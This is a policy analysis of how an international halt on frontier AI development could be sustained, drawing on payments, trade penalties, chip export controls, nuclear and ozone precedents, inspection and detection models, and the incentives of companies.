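| *C* | Least the laggard needs | Most the leader can pay without being tempted to race |
|---|---|---|
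| 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

At *C* = 1 no payment works, because the laggard needs twice as much as the leader can afford. Payments start to work when *C* reaches about 1.36, where the two amounts are equal, and above 2.79 the laggard needs no payment. Payments alone can therefore save a halt between governments that are moderately worried about catastrophe, but not between governments that are barely worried. Adding a penalty for racing can make a payment work even at *C* = 1. If a state that raced lost a further 0.05, the laggard would need only 0.12 and the leader could afford 0.13.

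If a safe win were worth $10 trillion (an invented figure), 0.07 of it would be about $700 billion, far more than any country gives in foreign aid. *Side payments*, a simulation of climate clubs held together by transfers, finds total flows of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so payments on this scale are not unique to AI. Who would pay whom is less certain than the amount. The leader has more to give up in an indefinite halt, so China might have to compensate the United States.

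### Why a payment might fail

The leader cannot see what the laggard believes. A laggard that puts *C* at 2 could claim it is 1.5 and ask for 0.12 instead of 0.07, and one that puts it at 3 could demand payment for staying in an agreement it would never leave. Words alone would convince nobody, so the laggard might build data centres to make its threat look serious. Other states might start AI projects to be paid for stopping them. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. Eight years later the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the agreement collapsed.

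A laggard could also spend the money on racing. If the leader pays everything in advance, the laggard keeps the money whether it pauses or races, so the payment gives it no reason to pause. Instalments work better, but only those not yet paid give it an incentive. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper on technology races, argues that instalments also fail. The leader will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. That argument is weaker for a real halt, in which the leader would not pull further ahead, but a new American president could still end the payments in a day.

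In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) concludes that payments among several states also make coalitions unstable, and he leaves them out of his model. In his example, three regions gain 300 by cooperating and divide it equally, 100 each. If a majority can make an agreement, two of them can switch to a division that gives them 110 each and leaves the third with 80. The third can then tempt one of the two away with a better offer, and so on without end. This example depends on majority rule, however. Neither the United States nor China could replace the other with a cheaper partner, so the danger is greater among the minor members, who might bargain over shares of a common fund for years.

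Members could instead pay a deposit that they would lose if they raced. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes a fund whose refunds give countries reasons to join, stay and comply. A deposit of 0.08 would keep the laggard in the halt at *C* = 2 just as well as a payment of 0.08 from the leader, and the leader would keep its money. The laggard should be willing to make the deposit, because without an agreement both would race and its expected payoff would be −0.07 instead of 0.27. The hard part is finding someone both sides would trust to hold the money. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, so China may not trust any bank that the United States would accept.

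### Technology in exchange for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on other members to share it, and Article VI commits the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps members with reactor safety, training and medical uses of radiation. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries able to build the bomb have done so, as Stafford and Trager point out, though President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a vast increase in the number of nuclear powers. They credit civilian help with influencing Egypt and Ukraine, among others. Alliances also contributed, and nobody knows how many countries would have refrained without that help.

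Both sides of this bargain have complained about it. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* reports a robust debate over whether the arrangement has done more harm than good, because peaceful assistance can bring a country closer to a weapon. India, which never joined the treaty, made its 1974 explosive with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The supplier countries then restricted their exports, and members without weapons objected that they were getting less than Article IV had promised. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their restrictions, so a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty received much of what members had been promised for giving up nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have also kept their arsenals.

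A halt on AI would avoid part of the last complaint, since the United States and China would also have to stop, though they would keep their existing models and most of the world's chips. The risk of helping a future violator would be greater than with nuclear technology, because reactor fuel needs considerable further enrichment or reprocessing before it can be used in a bomb, while chips that run a medical model can quickly be switched to training a forbidden one. The coalition should therefore provide computing to most members over a network, from clusters it controls. China would be unlikely to accept this dependence and would want the chips on its own soil, with inspectors on site.

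The model in *The IAEA Solution* shows when a leader and a laggard would make a deal like this. Two states accumulate AI knowledge. Each discovery benefits its owner, but all research risks accidents that harm both. At some unknown point, a discovery produces transformative AI, which brings a lasting gain to the state that gets there first and a lasting loss to the other. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them never changes. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing or to whatever they would have done without it.

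The laggard gets technology without paying for the research, and the leader is certain to finish first. Because the laggard never falls further behind, its threat to resume racing stays credible, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The leader would not have that reason if it paid in cash instead. When the prize is very large and ordinary advances are moderately valuable, the bargain holds only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, it holds only at a gap of two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader would rather keep everything. Stafford and Trager also find that the exchange can survive when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

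In this model, only the laggard halts, while the leader goes on to build transformative AI. If both halted, there would be no new discoveries, and the leader could share only what it already had, which would narrow the gap between them. In the example with *C* = 2, narrowing the gap from 0.1 to about 0.03 would be enough to make the laggard pause without any payment. The leader's expected result would fall from 0.73 to 0.58, a loss of 0.15, which is about twice what it would lose by paying. But the laggard would not have to rely on a promise of future payments, and that might be worth the difference to a government that distrusts Washington.

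### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for combining rewards with penalties. It set out to end the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone layer and were common in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect in January 1989, after at least 11 states with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so outsiders faced a group that made up most of the market from the start.

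Members could not import the chemicals from non-members after 1990 or export them to non-members after 1993. They later banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out lost its suppliers and customers among the members, and it lost more each time another country joined. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was following the rules. This suited Taiwan, which could not join but phased out the chemicals anyway. An agreement to halt AI development could include the same kind of exemption.

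China and India objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for repairing it. In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. The fund pays the additional cost of particular projects, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant, so a government cannot easily spend the money on something else. It has received more than $4 billion, which is small compared with the sums in the AI example. In 2009 the protocol became the first United Nations environmental treaty that every member state had ratified, and the world has since phased out nearly all the chemicals it covers.

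The effect of the trade rules is hard to separate from that of cheap substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the replacements. American officials estimated that a phase-out would cost the United States tens of billions of dollars over the following decades and bring benefits worth trillions, mainly by preventing skin cancer. With costs so low relative to the benefits, a modest fund and a credible trade ban were enough.

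Superintelligence has no such substitute. Narrow systems and existing models could provide some of what companies hope to sell, but they would not give a government the military advantage it might expect from superintelligence. It is hard to find a case in which major powers gave up a powerful weapon without having another to take its place. When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, it had thousands of nuclear weapons.

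A trade ban on AI would also be harder to apply. The members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning products made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was impractical. Almost everything made with forbidden AI would fall into this category. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they couldn't tell by inspecting a drug whether a forbidden model had helped design it.

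### Tariffs on everything an outsider sells

Nordhaus avoids this difficulty in his climate club, where all members charge the same tariff on every import from non-members, however it was made. Each member keeps the price of carbon emissions at or above an agreed minimum. His model divides the world into 15 regions and combines estimates of climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions with data on actual trade. It then searches for a coalition that no group of regions would want to join or leave.

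| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, changing constantly |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, changing constantly |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

Without a tariff, the club ends up with no members, even if it starts with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol. With moderate obligations, a small tariff brings in everyone. For example, suppose the other rich countries have joined at a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion a year by staying out and gains $35.5 billion a year by joining. Most of this change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain as a member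 by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, and that gain would disappear as they joined.

Another advantage of a small tariff over most punishments is that it benefits the countries that impose it, because it lowers the prices they pay foreign sellers. They therefore have no reason to hesitate, at least as long as no one retaliates. If members of an AI halt instead punished a holdout by resuming development, they would endanger themselves as well.

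The lower rows of the table are more relevant to AI. The tariff stays the same as restraint becomes more expensive, so most countries eventually prefer to pay it. In the American example, the difference between staying out and joining with a 4 percent tariff is $52 billion a year. A leader who, like Trump, thinks of AI rules in terms of trillions of dollars lost would readily accept a tariff of this size, but it could well persuade a country that has no frontier developers and would give up little by joining.

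Nordhaus prefers a general tariff to one based on the carbon in each product because a large part of American emissions comes from coal-fired power stations, and the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity. A tax on the carbon in its exports would therefore hardly affect those emissions. The ban on outsiders' AI services that MIRI's team proposes has the same weakness. It would protect companies in member states from cheaper rivals and remove one of their reasons to lobby against the halt. But a government building superintelligence for its army, or for a home market of a billion people, would lose little from the ban.

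### Retaliation

The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, because new trade law accompanying the treaty would forbid it. Hagen and Schneider drop that assumption in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection* and find that sanctions increase membership only if the club is already large when it introduces them. In a smaller club, retaliation harms members more than the sanctions help them, and cooperation breaks down. The club needs both Europe and the United States. Even when sanctions enlarge the club, the damage to trade can leave the world considerably poorer. *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions* (2022) adds that the threat of sanctions can still help a global club keep its members.

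The club's size would matter even without retaliation. If each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.5 in the linear model, fourteen members can impose a loss of 7, which is exactly what a state saves by staying out. An outsider prefers to join only once there are fifteen members, and from then on each new member makes joining more attractive for the rest. A club of four could not grow this way, because its restrictions would impose a loss of only 2.

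This is a serious difficulty for the plan in which middle powers form a coalition and press the superpowers to join. Coalition members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would agree in advance on the penalty for each step an outsider might take and impose it together, so that a superpower could not easily single one of them out. If the coalition grew large enough, each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining it.

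The plan would start once members had 20 percent of world GDP, and the United States would be among its targets. If Hagen and Schneider's result carries over from climate to AI, a coalition that size is probably too small to begin with trade penalties. The European Union and India, which could start the plan by themselves, bought about a fifth of American goods exports in 2024. Losing those sales would hurt the United States, but the EU and India rely on the American market to about the same extent. Washington could also offer any one member a private deal to leave. The coalition would do better to spend its first years recruiting and hold back the embargoes until Japan, South Korea, Britain and others had joined.

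China has often aimed trade penalties at single countries. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, China blocked nearly all Lithuanian imports. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from the company's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run out of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. The United States has given way too. In October 2025 China announced wide controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Three weeks later the two governments agreed to suspend both those controls and a new American rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

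Members could protect one another by compensating any member that suffers retaliation. Taiwan did this for Lithuania in 2022 with a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit. This was affordable because China had been buying only about 1 percent of Lithuania's exports. Compensating the Netherlands or South Korea for the loss of the Chinese market would cost many times more, and the coalition would have to agree on the funding before imposing any penalty.

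### What chip controls have achieved

Denying chips to outsiders is the most direct penalty, because it weakens a rival project as well as punishing the state behind it. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could cut off the supply almost completely. According to MIRI's team, no outside country could then produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips it already had would gradually fail or become obsolete. If China is the holdout, the past four years of chip export controls are a better guide.

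The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Japan placed controls on 23 kinds of chip-making equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands had never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, and in September 2023 it began requiring export licences for the company's better deep-ultraviolet machines as well. The delay between announcement and enforcement gave Chinese factories time to stock up, and China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a processor that a Chinese factory had made using the older machines, about two generations behind TSMC's best. The controls have kept China behind in chip manufacturing, but they have also given it a strong reason to build its own industry.

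Chips have also reached China in other ways. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024. In November 2026, The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* described a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the models' developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China. Some developers used such chips outside China. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* reports that, under American rules from the same month, large foreign data centres that want Nvidia chips must certify that they do not serve Chinese customers. A certificate is easy to falsify, so the rule's effect will depend largely on whether anyone checks.

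American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said the head of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without saying why. Its chief executive,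 who had negotiated the arrangement with Trump, had lost his job the week before.

China did not want many of the chips. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not let them in. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them. Several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, enough to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day. But a government that turns away hundreds of thousands of chips to avoid depending on a rival will not join a halt just to get more. If chips are to be a reward for China, the offer would have to include something it cannot soon make itself, such as the most advanced lithography machines, and that would make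 a later Chinese violation much more dangerous.

Restrictions on chip sales have so far cost the country imposing them little. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue next year, but the company expects no effect on its total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips. A halt would remove many of those customers. Nvidia, TSMC and their governments would then have far more to gain from selling to a holdout, and the coalition might have to pay them not to sell.

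The existing controls are also a poor test of whether penalties can bring a state into an agreement. They were meant to preserve an American lead, there was no treaty for China to join, and the United States has never told China what it could do to have them lifted. A penalty meant to persuade a state to join needs published terms for ending it. The H200 rules show that officials can attach detailed conditions to each shipment, and a coalition could instead supply chips only to data centres that had admitted its inspectors.

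## Assuring members that the others comply

Rewards and penalties can influence only conduct that other members can see. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a large membership is worth little when members cannot see whether the others comply. The convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing and possessing biological weapons. It has nearly 190 parties but no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

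The Soviet government enlarged its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory but could not prove it. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

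The Soviets were just as suspicious. Ken Alibek, then second in command at Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret biological weapons programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviets put little trust in this because they could not check it.

### How much detection deters cheating

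A government that cheats in secret gains something if nobody notices and loses something if the others find out in time to respond. Cheating does not pay when

chance of timely detection × loss if caught > gain if undetected.

The loss is the difference between what a cheat gets if it escapes notice and what it gets if it does not.

Roussel and colleagues do not model detection, but their formulas can be used to calculate how likely it must be to remove the gain from cheating. In the earlier example of a leader and a close laggard, with *C*, the badness of a catastrophe, set to 2, the laggard gets 0.269 by pausing and 0.342 by racing unnoticed, a gain of 0.073. If the leader notices and resumes at once, both race and the laggard gets −0.071, about 0.41 less than if it had escaped notice. Dividing the gain by this loss gives 0.18, so an 18 percent chance of detection is enough to remove the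 laggard's gain, even though more than four in five violations would go unnoticed.

Late detection raises that figure. If half of all findings came too late to matter, the total chance of detection would have to be 35 percent. It would also have to be 35 percent if findings came in time but the leader responded to only half of them. With both problems, it would have to be 71 percent. The required chance also depends on how much the two governments fear a catastrophe.

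| *C* | Detection needed if the leader always responds | Detection needed if it responds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 62% |
| 2 | 18% | 35% |
| 2.5 | 6% | 12% |

At *C* = 1, no payment could keep the laggard in the halt, but inspections could if they had a 50 percent chance of catching it in time. Since neither government can see how worried the other is, aiming well above 18 percent would be prudent.

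The leader must also be willing to respond to cheating. At *C* = 2 it would be, because it would do better in an open race than by waiting. But in the earlier case, where the leader puts *C* at 5 and the laggard puts it at 2, the leader would keep pausing, so the laggard could cheat openly. Members would then need some other penalty. One that lowered the laggard's payoff by 0.2 would deter it if the chance of detection were at least 37 percent.

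Deterring a rival from cheating takes less inspection than becoming confident that it is complying. In the assurance game where being left behind is a disaster, a state holds back only if it is at least five sixths sure that its rival is complying. Suppose it starts out 60 percent sure, and inspections have an 18 percent chance each year of exposing a continuing violation. It would need seven years of clean reports to become five sixths sure. If inspections had a 50 percent chance each year, two years would be enough.

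### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a defector needs to go from starting a violation to gaining a decisive result. The other members must detect the violation early enough to act within that time. Nuclear inspectors already work to similar deadlines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within a month, but allows itself a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work before it can be used in a weapon. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran chose limits that would keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

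Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates a breakout time for a pause between two AI powers. The follower starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. It advances at first mostly by absorbing the leader's methods, so it slows down as it gets closer and has less left to absorb. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 in an open race. By the rule above, deterring a breakout requires a 32 percent chance of detecting it (0.7 divided by 2.2). If findings arrive at random but at a steady rate, an average of one every 31 months gives that chance within a year.

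That modest standard becomes stricter over time. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while development is paused, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips.

| Months into the pause | Breakout time in months | Longest average wait for a finding that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months |

Faster detection costs more, and in this example the two countries stop being willing to pay for it after about 19 months. They would stop after about 11 months if the leader needed two months to restart development, and after nearly 32 if monitoring cost half as much. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures show the direction of each factor's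 effect and do not predict how long a treaty would last.

The breakout time shrinks only because chips accumulate. The MIRI draft would let its Executive Council cap yearly AI chip production, which could slow or nearly stop the decline. Gan also treats the moment the follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive, which may exaggerate the temptation. In the same calibration, a leader that noticed nothing and resumed on schedule after 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

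In Gan's model, too, the leader can be unwilling to restart AI development. The underlying scenario gives a race an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believed the risk was that high, the leader would not restart during the first six months, whatever it discovered. After that, safety research done during the pause would have made a race safe enough for the leader's threat to restart to be believable.

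### Finding the chips and checking their use

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would compare each member's register of chip clusters with what they found on site and with factory records. To make this easier, Scher and colleagues would require members to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and every site might have to be reachable within 12 hours of inspectors landing at an international airport. They would also count a broken chip as working until inspectors had confirmed its destruction, so that nobody could write off chips and keep them.

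Visiting declared sites does not rule out undeclared ones. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities at Tuwaitha and reported nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb elsewhere, partly in other buildings on the same site. The agency discovered this only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

To find undeclared clusters, intelligence services and police would use satellite images, power consumption, sales records and interviews with technicians who build data centres. Their chances of finding a cluster depend on its size. Including cooling, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town, while 1,000 draw about as much as a large hospital. The table shows how hard Scher and colleagues think each size of cluster is to find, and how long it would take to complete a forbidden training run at the speed they assume.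 The last column gives the time for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a scale that the largest training runs had passed by 2025.

| H100 chips | How hard to find | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |

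A cluster of 1,000 chips could pass the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations before anyone noticed. This is tolerable for now, because the ceiling is well below the scale of existing models, and the clusters that are hardest to find are too slow to train anything much beyond today's frontier. The most worrying clusters are probably those with between 1,000 and 10,000 chips, which might escape detection and could complete a very large run. Better algorithms would make smaller clusters more dangerous.

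Inspectors at the large data centres, whose locations are known, would have to tell forbidden training from permitted use. With the algorithms of 2025, training moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does. Members could therefore connect their chips with cables too slow for training, and inspectors would mainly have to check the cables. Power measurements and reruns of declared work would provide a further check. The IAEA already carries out continuous surveillance on a large scale, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities around the world. But a data centre that used existing models for forbidden research would look much like one that used them for permitted work, and Scher and colleagues consider it unclear how hard such research would be to monitor.

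Inspectors would need to make fewer visits if chips could report how they were being used, but such chips were not ready in late 2025. Scher and colleagues adopted an earlier estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a state's covert attempts to break them, and they knew of no significant recent progress. Less secure versions might take only months. In the meantime, a halt would need inspectors permanently on site.

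A state could also tamper with the chips during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine about one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. If a state slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, there would be a 63 percent chance that the sample included at least one. With 200, the chance would still be 18 percent.

No single method has to be very good. Four methods that each had a 5 percent chance of exposing a violation in time would together have a chance of almost 19 percent. This holds only if the methods fail independently, but a government that knows all four would try to defeat them all at once.

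### Research and the people who do it

Research on better algorithms is the hardest activity to detect. It needs no large building, and the draft leaves up to 10²² operations unmonitored, which is enough to test many ideas. Inspectors could catch some forbidden research indirectly, because an unfamiliar technique in the code that developers submit for medium-sized models would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules. But a state with a secret programme would be unlikely to use its discoveries in a model it had to declare.

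Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills a secret AI project would need, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. If each person on such a project had a 1 in 200 chance of reporting it within the breakout time, a team of 40 would have an 18 percent chance of being exposed, and a team of 200 would have a 63 percent chance.

The Soviet programme suggests that each participant can be far less likely to reveal a secret project in a closed state. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme over some fifteen years before a senior scientist defected, though many of them did not know its purpose. China would probably learn more from American whistleblowers and newspapers than the United States would from Chinese ones, so the United States has more reason to insist on physical inspections. Existing AI models could also do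 some of a secret project's work, leaving fewer people who might talk.

### Challenge inspections and false alarms

Many of these methods produce hints, and some hints will be wrong. Suppose that a member has a 2 percent chance of cheating in a given year, and that monitoring flags half of all cheats but also 5 percent of honest members. Only 17 percent of flags would be correct. A leader that resumed development at every flag would usually end the halt by mistake. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that every finding is true.

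The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections within 24 hours, which could settle many of these cases. If these inspections confirmed 90 percent of real violations and wrongly confirmed 1 percent of false alarms, about 95 percent of confirmed alarms would be real violations. A state could hardly move 1,000 chips unnoticed in 24 hours, but it could erase the files that showed what the chips had been used for.

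The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a discouraging precedent. It has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no party is known to have requested one. A party that did would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and could expect a similar request in return.

That convention does have a better voting rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. If this rule applied to the MIRI draft's council of two, the accused could no longer block an inspection alone. If the founders insist on keeping their veto, the members could at least agree beforehand to treat a refusal as evidence of a violation.

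### Rules enforced by the chips

Members could also build chips that block forbidden training. The tamper-resistant processors that Aarne and Petrie study might be used only to prove what a chip had done, or also to block whatever the agreement forbids. If they block forbidden work, changing the rules takes cryptographic signatures from all or most members, so no government can suddenly lift the restrictions on its own chips.

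Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement relying on verification alone would probably be more stable than one in which the chips themselves enforce the rules. Under verification alone, any member could defect openly and put all its chips to forbidden use at once, but the others could do the same, so whoever left first would gain only a small lead. If chips enforced the rules, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the restrictions could race ahead while its rivals were still trying to unlock their chips.

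The stability condition from the earlier discussion of a frozen balance of power shows how much a state's ability to break the locks on its own chips could matter. If winning is worth 1.5, staying is worth 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state does better by defecting if its chance of winning is above 74 percent. Suppose leaving a verified agreement gives a state a 55 percent chance. Its expected result is 0.74, less than the 1 it gets by staying, so it stays. If breaking the locks gives it an 80 percent chance, its expected result is 1.08, so it defects.

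This comparison assumes that the state is sure it can break the locks. If it expected to fail half the time, and failure led to an open race with even odds, its expected result would drop to 0.88 and it would stay in the agreement. The case against chip-based enforcement therefore depends on how easily a state could bypass the locks in secret, which is hard to judge until engineers have built them and others have tried to break them.

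Aarne and Petrie think enforcement built into chips would help prevent a sudden collapse into an unrestricted race, and would be safer if even a brief violation could do catastrophic damage or bring a decisive advantage. With nearly continuous verification, such a violation would have to succeed within perhaps hours, and in April 2025 they considered that implausible. This still seems right for training, since even 100,000 H100s would need 12 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. It is less certain for a state that already had a dangerous model and only had to run it. A halt that began soon would have to rely on inspectors, because the chips already in use don't have built-in enforcement.

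### Inspections and secrets

Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see things a government has good reason to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that would prove compliance can also make a country less secure. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that the inspections would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats.

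In an AI halt, inspectors who leaked the leader's methods to the follower would also shorten the breakout time, because the follower would absorb those methods faster. In Gan's model, halving the rate of absorption lengthens the breakout time from 12 months to almost 15.

One remedy is to let inspectors measure one thing while the rest stays hidden. Under START I, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. Similarly, a power meter can show how heavily a data centre is being used without revealing what it computes. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could examine code and data under supervision but could not take any storage device away. Scher and colleagues would also allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, such as the data centres of intelligence agencies.

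They acknowledge that unequal treatment might seem unfair. It would also show any member that wanted to cheat where to hide its work. In 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain on mutual visits to biological facilities, but the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, and doubts about Russia's military sites remain. Members of a halt could reduce this danger by keeping large clusters of AI chips out of their most secret buildings, though armed forces that depend on AI would resist.

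The processors that Aarne and Petrie propose could eventually ease the conflict. They would release only agreed information, such as the number of operations a training run had used, and the operator would see each request and could refuse it. Each side might suspect that a processor designed by the other had a hidden flaw, so Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two, one from each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. That might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 percent of the price of a chip, which governments could easily afford if the arrangement kept foreign inspectors out of their military data centres.

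## Keeping companies and researchers inside the halt

A government that joins a halt still has to make its own companies and researchers obey. Companies own most of the chips, employ the researchers, and would lose revenue. A company that objects can lobby its government to withdraw, move its work to a country outside the halt, or sell to a project there. Researchers can also emigrate and take their knowledge with them.

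### What companies have to lose

Even companies that would like a slower pace hesitate to slow down first. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week one company holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over that company's customers, investors and best researchers. A pause also sets a company back further as AI takes over research. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If AI systems could do all of a rival's research, the rival might do several months' work in that time.

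A halt that bound every company would remove this fear, and a short one might suit some of them. Each generation of models costs more than the last, and Reed Albergotti, a Semafor editor quoted in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, argues that investors could see a clearer path to profit if the laboratories spent less on racing. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced its six-week delay, although a broker also began recommending them that day. An indefinite halt would suit the companies less. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November, presumably because investors expected much better models. Chip makers would lose sooner, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry should slow down.

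Companies in holdout states have the strongest motive to lobby against joining the agreement. As MIRI's governance team points out, they would keep the profits if they succeeded but would never pay damages for a catastrophe that killed everyone. In 2025, industry executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into a political fund to support AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Such spending does not always work. Candidates who backed regulation did well in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that business loses influence over an issue as voters start to care about it.

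A company that needs 100,000 chips can threaten to move abroad more easily than it can move. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Holly Buck argues that a moratorium on data centres would not halt AI development but would change where it happens and who has access to it. That objection is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against a treaty that included the chip-supply states, because under such a treaty a company that left would have trouble equipping a new site. A finished model is far easier to move. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion numbers take up about 700 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a portable drive.

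### Voluntary restraint in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In 2025 OpenAI had added a similar condition that lets it relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Under these policies, one company's carelessness can lead others to loosen their safeguards.

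Many employees wanted more restraint than their employers had promised. In July more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that did not bind the companies. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

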